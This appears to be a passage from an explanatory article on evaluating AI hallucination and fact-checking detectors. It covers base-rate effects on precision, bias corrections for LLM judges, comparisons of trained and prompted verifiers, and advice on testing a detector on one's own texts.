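A flag multiplies the odds that a statement is unsupported by r/f, the recall divided by the false-positive rate, which is 7 here. At a base rate of 50%, this raises the odds from 1:1 to 7:1, so seven out of eight flags are right. At a base rate of 2%, the same detector raises the odds from 1:49 to 1:7, so only one in eight is right. For half of the flags to be right at a base rate of 2%, r/f would have to be 49. With a recall of 0.70, that means a false-positive rate of about 1.4%.

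A detector with low precision can still be useful. At the 2% base rate, someone who read all 1,000 statements would need 200 minutes per error found. Reading only the 112 flagged statements avoids most of that work, though it misses 6 of the 20 errors. Deleting every flagged statement without human review would be harmful, because it would remove 98 sound statements along with 14 bad ones.

Researchers often balance their benchmarks so that a detector can't get high accuracy by never flagging anything. But precision and F1 depend on the share of hallucinations in the test set, and the share in actual use is often very different. HalluPeer's unaltered peer reviews had fewer than two hallucinations per 100 reviews. About 55% of the test answers in ToolHACE contain an error, but when Ivanov and colleagues let four small models answer without inserting any errors, language-model judges confirmed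 hallucinations in only 24% of the answers.

Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on the proportion of errors to sound statements, so they are the better figures to carry over from a benchmark to actual use. They still change if the errors in actual use are subtler than those in the benchmark, or if the sound statements are harder to check.

### Estimating the true rate from a flawed detector

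The same arithmetic also works backwards. The share of statements that a detector flags, q, consists of correct flags and false alarms, so q = rπ + f(1 − π). Solving for the base rate gives:

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

If the detector above flags 16% of a large collection, the estimated hallucination rate is (0.16 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10), or 10%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as judges. It corrects only the total, so it can't be used to identify which flags are false alarms.

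An earlier paper, *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023), made a simpler correction. George and Stuhlmüller used GPT-4 to check claims in summaries of research abstracts, then inspected about a hundred of its verdicts. They agreed with every "supported" verdict and with 66% of the "unsupported" ones, so they multiplied all reported hallucination counts by two thirds. This lowered the count per summary from 0.93 to 0.62 for ChatGPT and from 2.32 to 1.55 for Claude 2. But the 66% is the precision of the "unsupported" verdicts, which rises with the share of claims that are actually hallucinated. Using one factor for all models therefore probably understates the counts for models that hallucinate most and overstates them for those that hallucinate least.

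The Rogan–Gladen correction needs a detector that is better than guessing. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states this condition as recall above the false-positive rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the estimate is still unstable when the gap between the two is small. With a recall of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 0.60, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate moves the estimate by ten percentage points.

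A more common problem is that r and f are estimates from a small labeled sample. If the false-positive rate of 0.10 comes from 100 supported statements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.16, and the estimated base rate anywhere from 0% to 18%. If the flag rate is below the estimate of f, the formula gives a negative base rate. At a base rate of 10%, an error in f shifts the result nine times as much as an equal error in r, so most of the labeling effort should go into supported statements. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a method for dividing the labels between supported and unsupported statements to narrow that interval.

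The labeled sample also has to resemble the material being corrected. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether items from different peer reviews were similar. On 164 pairs labeled by people, the model's recall was 87% and its false-positive rate was 3%. The study used these rates to correct the model's results for 65,704 pairs. Some of these pairs came from two human reviewers, but the labeled sample included no pairs of that kind. The study describes the assumption that the error rates carry over as plausible but untested.

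*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which a detector flagged no failures in tests of an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model scored each test conversation, and an automatic gate decided whether the conversation passed. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as mishandled order confirmations. In a set of 220 conversations, the model noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, so the notes had no effect.

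Zhang, Wang and Lei conclude that the true rate can't be inferred from a flag rate of zero. This holds for their gate, whose recall for these defects was practically zero, but not for every detector. If a detector with a known recall of 0.70 flagged none of 100 statements, the base rate would very likely be below 5%. They also estimate that a gate with a recall of about 0.2 might undercount by a factor of three to six. They rightly call this only a rough guide, since nobody had measured the false-positive rate and the recall figure is based on recurring kinds of defect rather than single conversations.

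*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also describes an estimator, PPI++, that doesn't divide by r − f. It starts with the share of unsupported statements in the labeled sample, then adds a fraction of the difference between the detector's flag rate on the full collection and its rate on the sample. If people find 11% unsupported in a sample where the detector flags 17%, and the detector flags 16% of the full collection, adding half the difference gives 10.5%. A useless detector does little harm because the method can set the fraction near zero. However, PPI++ needs labels for the same model's output, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction can in principle reuse one set of error rates for several models.

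### Correcting a panel of judges

Jain and colleagues, whose judges approved most of the invalid programming feedback, tried to correct for this bias by using several judges at once. They wanted to estimate the share of each model's feedback that was valid. People checked the feedback from six models and labeled between 86.5% and 95.4% of each model's feedback as valid. The worst estimate by a single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points.

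A majority vote of all 14 judges was still off by up to 14.8 points. Much of this error came from missing data, since 9.7% of the verdicts were absent or didn't match the feedback they were meant to judge. After Jain and colleagues repaired most of these, the largest error was 4.8 points. That is slightly worse than guessing that 91% of every model's feedback was valid, which would have been off by at most 4.5 points.

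Their "minority veto" rejects an item if at least 4 of the 14 judges call it invalid. It lowered the largest error to 2.8 points and was much less sensitive to missing verdicts. Choosing the threshold of 4 required human labels.

The veto is better at estimating how many feedback items are invalid than at identifying which ones are. It caught 30.9% of the invalid items, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote, and rejected 4.5% of the valid ones. About 7.5% of all items were invalid, so the veto would have rejected about 6.5% of the items, close to the true share. But only a little over a third of those rejected would have been invalid. The estimate is close because misses and false alarms roughly cancel out, which they would not do if the share of invalid items changed much. No voting rule could catch every invalid item, because more than a quarter of them were missed by all 14 judges.

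The second method extends the flag-rate equation to many judges. The share of a model's feedback that a judge approves should equal:

share valid × approval rate for valid items + share invalid × approval rate for invalid items

Fourteen models write feedback and the same 14 judge it, which gives 196 observed shares. The 42 unknowns are the share of each model's feedback that is valid and two approval rates for each judge. A program looks for the values that fit best, with a penalty that keeps them close to the human labels where these exist.

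Without any labels, the regression's largest error was 15.8 points, because judges that all approve too much produce the same high approval rates as feedback that is mostly valid. With one model's feedback labeled, the regression did about as well as the minority veto. With five models' feedback labeled, its error averaged 1.2 points over six runs, each tested on the one remaining model. The veto's 2.8 points is the worst of six results, not an average, so the regression's advantage is probably smaller than it looks. The regression assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rate whichever model wrote the feedback.

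A different prompt might have been a simpler improvement. The judges' prompt included one worked example, and the only feedback item the paper prints from it is labeled "valid". If the judges tended to choose the label in their example, as GPT-3 did, the example may have added to the bias toward "valid" that the two methods then had to correct.

### Small trained verifiers

Small models trained for fact-checking are an alternative to prompting a general model. MiniCheck, the detector from earlier comparisons, has 7 billion parameters. Seo and colleagues trained a similar model, ClearCheck, from Llama 3.1 8B on about 57,000 text pairs from ANLI and 25,000 synthetic statements that require combining facts from several documents. On CLEARFACTS, macro F1 was 81.2 for MiniCheck, 83.8 for ClearCheck and 88.7 for o1 with nine examples.

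Small verifiers do worst on material unlike their training data. MiniCheck scored 82.0 on LLM-AggreFact, which is mostly summaries and answers, but only 59.3 on CoverBench's tables and structured data, where it was more than 15 points behind o1. Training on the synthetic statements narrowed this weakness. A model that Seo and colleagues trained on ANLI alone scored 58.5 on CoverBench and 75.6 on Hover, and adding the statements raised these scores to 66.0 and 81.0. Its score on LLM-AggreFact hardly changed.

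Si and colleagues compared more detectors, including their own FaithLens, on the cleaned versions of 12 of these datasets. FaithLens is a model with 8 billion parameters that explains its verdicts. The table gives average macro F1 and, where they report it, the cost of running 1,200 checks.

| Detector | Type | Macro F1 | Cost of 1,200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | Trained | 86.4 | $0.10 |
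| GPT-5.2 | Prompted | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | Prompted | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| MiniCheck | Trained | 80.7 | not given |
| ClearCheck | Trained | 80.1 | not given |
| o1 | Prompted | 76.8 | $140.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompted | 56.3 | not given |

The cost difference is far more certain than the ranking. A million checks would cost about $80 with FaithLens and nearly $13,000 with GPT-5.2, although the FaithLens figure covers only computing time, not the work of training the model. Prompting doesn't have to be expensive, since the same number of checks would cost about $1,000 with DeepSeek's model.

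The accuracy of the prompted models depends on the prompt. In Seo and colleagues' tests, o1 scored 85.4 without examples in the prompt, more than eight points above its score here. Those tests covered all of CLEARFACTS, which contains these 12 datasets and two others. A lead of 0.3 points over GPT-5.2 could easily disappear with a better prompt. Scores also varied widely across the 12 datasets, from 70.0 to 91.0 for MiniCheck, a trained detector, and from 72.7 to 93.5 for GPT-5.2, which was prompted.

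### Training on the target material

Training helps most when the training data come from the same kind of text as the statements to be checked. Ivanov and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model, on different datasets and tested it on ToolHACE's answers based on tool output. The prompted models reached an average F1 of about 65 for both responses and spans.

| Training data | Test language | Response F1 | Span F1 |
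|---|---|---|---|
| ToolHACE | English | 95.4 | 79.0 |
| RAGTruth | English | 72.0 | 44.3 |
| Synthetic tool-call errors from another source | English | 56.0 | 47.3 |
| PsiloQA | English | 55.7 | 44.0 |
| ToolHACE | Russian | 46.6 | 73.8 |

A model with 2 billion parameters was far better than GPT-4o at judging whole responses when it had the right training data. When trained on data from other tasks, it was much worse than the prompted models at locating errors. An even smaller detector, ModernBERT-base trained on PsiloQA, had an F1 of 0.15 out of 100 on error-free answers, so it must have flagged errors in nearly all of them.

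Changing the language halved the best detector's response score. Its span score held up only because ToolHACE scores spans just in the responses where the detector named the right type of error. The score of 95.4 may also overstate how well the detector would work in everyday use. The same programs inserted most of the errors in the training and test data, so a detector could have learned giveaways besides those that Ivanov and colleagues noticed and removed.

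### Decision models

Decision models, released in 2026, are fast and cheap because they choose among fixed verdicts and return a probability for each instead of writing text. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them with the general-purpose model gpt-6-sol on 9,852 items. The decision models took 0.2 to 0.6 seconds per item, compared with about 2 seconds for gpt-6-sol, and cost 0.5% to 10% as much.

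The best decision model for each kind of error matched gpt-6-sol's balanced accuracy on statements that a source doesn't support and on invented facts. It came within 3 points on factual contradictions, but was 4 points behind on texts that contradict themselves and 8 behind on responses that break an instruction. gpt-6-sol had to answer without an explanation, so it might do better if it could write out its reasoning first.

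Models with equal scores behaved very differently. The table shows results for three models on 2,675 RAGTruth responses, with precision calculated for a base rate of 10%.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 10% | Cost of 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx (decision model) | 82.7% | 68.5% | 3.2% | 0.70 | $0.03 |
| jev (decision model) | 82.5% | 79.4% | 14.4% | 0.38 | $0.08 |
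| gpt-6-sol | 82.7% | 94.1% | 28.8% | 0.27 | $4.10 |

Balanced accuracy is not enough to choose between these models, which score about the same but make different errors. pplx would miss almost a third of the unsupported responses, while gpt-6-sol would overwhelm its reader with flags. Some of gpt-6-sol's apparent false alarms are probably real hallucinations, since RAGTruth's annotators overlooked many.

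Liu, Xue and colleagues also tested cascades, in which the best decision model passes the items it is least confident about to another decision model. This raised balanced accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 points on three of the five kinds of error, at 1% to 3% of gpt-6-sol's cost. Cascades helped little or not at all with self-contradictions and broken instructions, where the models' confidence was less reliable in predicting whether they were right.

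### Checking claims against the world

Most of these results concern statements that come with a source, but a fact-checker often has to find the source first. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, had two models write 92 news stories about events that were false or had wrong details, such as a tennis final on the wrong date. They split the stories by hand into 1,337 single claims and checked each one. The table shows GPT-4o's verdicts on the 697 claims from its own stories, of which 532 were false. A correct verdict counts even if its reasoning was faulty.

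| GPT-4o's verdict | True claims, no search | False claims, no search | True claims, with search | False claims, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 87% | 39% | 68% | 72% |
| Wrong | 2% | 5% | 15% | 13% |
| None given | 11% | 56% | 18% | 16% |

Without search results, GPT-4o verified true claims much better than false ones, mainly because it gave no verdict on more than half of the false claims. When it did give one, it was correct on 88% of the false claims and 97% of the true ones. Yao and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because true claims are more likely to appear in the training data. This could also explain why GPT-4o failed on 80% of the claims from local news but only 39% of those from national news, counting missing verdicts and faulty reasoning as failures.

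Giving GPT-4o web search results reduced the share of claims left without a verdict from 45% to 16%, but raised the share judged wrongly from 4.7% to 13%. GPT-4o also no longer did better on true claims than on false ones. Its recall as a detector rose from 39% to 72%, and its false-positive rate rose from 2% to 15%. At a base rate of 10%, its precision would fall from 0.64 to 0.35. These figures are rough because there are few true claims, but search clearly made GPT-4o more likely to give a verdict as well as better informed.

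Of the 92 wrong verdicts with search, 55 followed irrelevant results, 10 followed an empty search, and 27 came from faulty reasoning. The search found nothing for 114 claims, but GPT-4o gave a verdict on 74 of them and was right on 64. Yao and colleagues think it may have taken the empty search as a sign that the claim was false. Treating an empty search that way works well when three quarters of the claims are false. In ordinary news, where most claims are true and many local facts are hard to find online, it would produce false alarms. GPT-4o is now an old model and newer ones search better, but an empty search is still ambiguous for any model.

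### Fact-checkers in public use

People already use language models to check facts. On the social network X, users can ask the chatbots Grok and Perplexity about a post by mentioning them in a reply. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) notes that platforms have moved away from human fact-checkers. It also cites early evidence linking the chatbots' launch to less use of Community Notes, which lets users attach corrections to posts.

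Grok's measured accuracy depends on who judges it. *Fact-check?* (2026) used Perplexity to check the main claim of 600 posts that Grok had already checked. Where Perplexity reached a clear verdict, it agreed with 149 of Grok's 177 "true" verdicts (84%) and 142 of its 178 "false" verdicts (80%). An earlier study by Renault and colleagues, which *Fact-check?* cites for comparison, hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts and found that Grok agreed with them 57.9% of the time. *Asking Grok* (2026) cites a similar figure of about 54%.

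The professionals chose among "false", "uncertain" and "true", which leaves more room for disagreement, and the Perplexity figures exclude posts it couldn't resolve. But two chatbots may rely on the same web pages and make the same mistakes, so their agreement probably overstates their accuracy. Even if the higher figures are right, about one in five of Grok's "false" verdicts would be wrong.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports a more favorable result. Over three months, a system built on a language model wrote 1,614 Community Notes on X. It searched the web and the platform before writing, and could handle both images and text. More than 42,000 people rated its notes and 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters with different political views rated the AI notes more positively than the human notes, and commented that the AI notes used more neutral language and better sources.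 The ratings measure how helpful people found a note, not whether it was right, and they don't show how many false posts the system would have missed.

### Testing a detector before relying on it

A newspaper or hospital can't predict from these results how well a given detector will work on its own texts. It can find out by testing the detector on a small sample of them, but it should first write down what counts as support, because the definition can matter more than the choice of model. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models answer clinical questions and attach exact quotations from medical guidelines to each claim. For Claude Opus 5, the quotations supported 97.7% of the claims at least partly but only 37.1% fully. When the rest of the guideline sections that the model had read also counted as evidence, 85.1% of the claims had full support. The share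 of "unsupported" claims in the same answers is therefore about 2%, 63% or 15%, depending on the definition.

The rule should cover true statements that the source doesn't mention, reasonable inferences, rounded numbers and exaggerations. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that an annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied the instruction about overstated claims more strictly. Two people labeled the same 49 claims and agreed on 87.8% of them, a check that shows whether the rule is clear enough to use.

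Next, people label a sample of statements from actual use. Two people should work independently, because each will overlook something. In 80 conversations from the ordering agent, one annotator found defects in 15 and the other in 9, but both found defects in only 8 of the same conversations. People who label specialized texts need to know the subject. When George and Stuhlmüller gave academic claims to non-experts, the raters agreed on only 38% of the unsupported ones.

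When errors are rare, a random sample contains too few of them. At a base rate of 2%, 300 statements would include about six. Labeling samples of both flagged and unflagged statements, then scaling up each group, is more efficient. Suppose a detector flags 1,600 of 10,000 statements. People read 200 of the flagged ones and find 88 unsupported, then read 200 of the unflagged ones and find 7. Scaled up, that makes 704 errors found and 294 missed, for a recall of 71%. Because the estimate of missed errors is based on only 7 cases, the true recall could be anywhere from about 54% to 83%. Labeling more unflagged statements narrows the range.

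The prompts can then be compared on this sample. One version has only the written rule, and another adds equal numbers of supported and unsupported examples so that neither label dominates. The instruction has to stay the same in both. Several sets of examples are better than one, since a single example changed the acceptance rate by up to 16 points in Ahmad and colleagues' test. A version with reasoning is also worth testing. The best-scoring prompt should be tested again on statements that weren't used to choose it, because its first score is partly luck. If the examples don't improve results on those statements, there is no reason to keep them.

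The report on the winning prompt should give recall and the false-positive rate separately, with the number of statements used to compute each and an estimate of the base rate. With 100 unsupported statements, a recall of 70% is uncertain by about nine points either way. Breaking the figures down by kind of error also helps, since a detector may catch invented facts but miss subtle exaggerations.

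The decision threshold depends on how harmful each error is. If a false alarm does harm A and a miss does harm M, flagging a statement is worthwhile when the probability that it is unsupported exceeds A / (A + M). If a miss is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 10%. The same reasoning applies to choosing a detector. At a base rate of 10%, gpt-6-sol would find 26 more of every 100 unsupported responses than pplx but raise 230 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a miss is more than about nine times as harmful as a false alarm. At a base rate of 2%, a miss would have to be more than 49 times as harmful.

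This rule assumes that a stated probability of 10% matches an actual frequency of one in ten, which is seldom true. All six models in Liu, Xue and colleagues' comparison were overconfident on average. A safer method is to try several thresholds on the labeled sample, scale the misses and false alarms to the expected base rate, and choose the threshold whose errors do the least total harm.

People review the doubtful cases, but a model's confidence identifies only some of them. gpt-6-sol gave 88% of its verdicts a probability of at least 0.9, and these included 69% of its errors. A person who reviewed only the other 12% would see fewer than a third of the errors. Reviewers therefore also need a regular random sample of the confident verdicts, including statements the detector did not flag. That sample will also show when a change to the model, the prompt or the kind of text has shifted the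 error rates.
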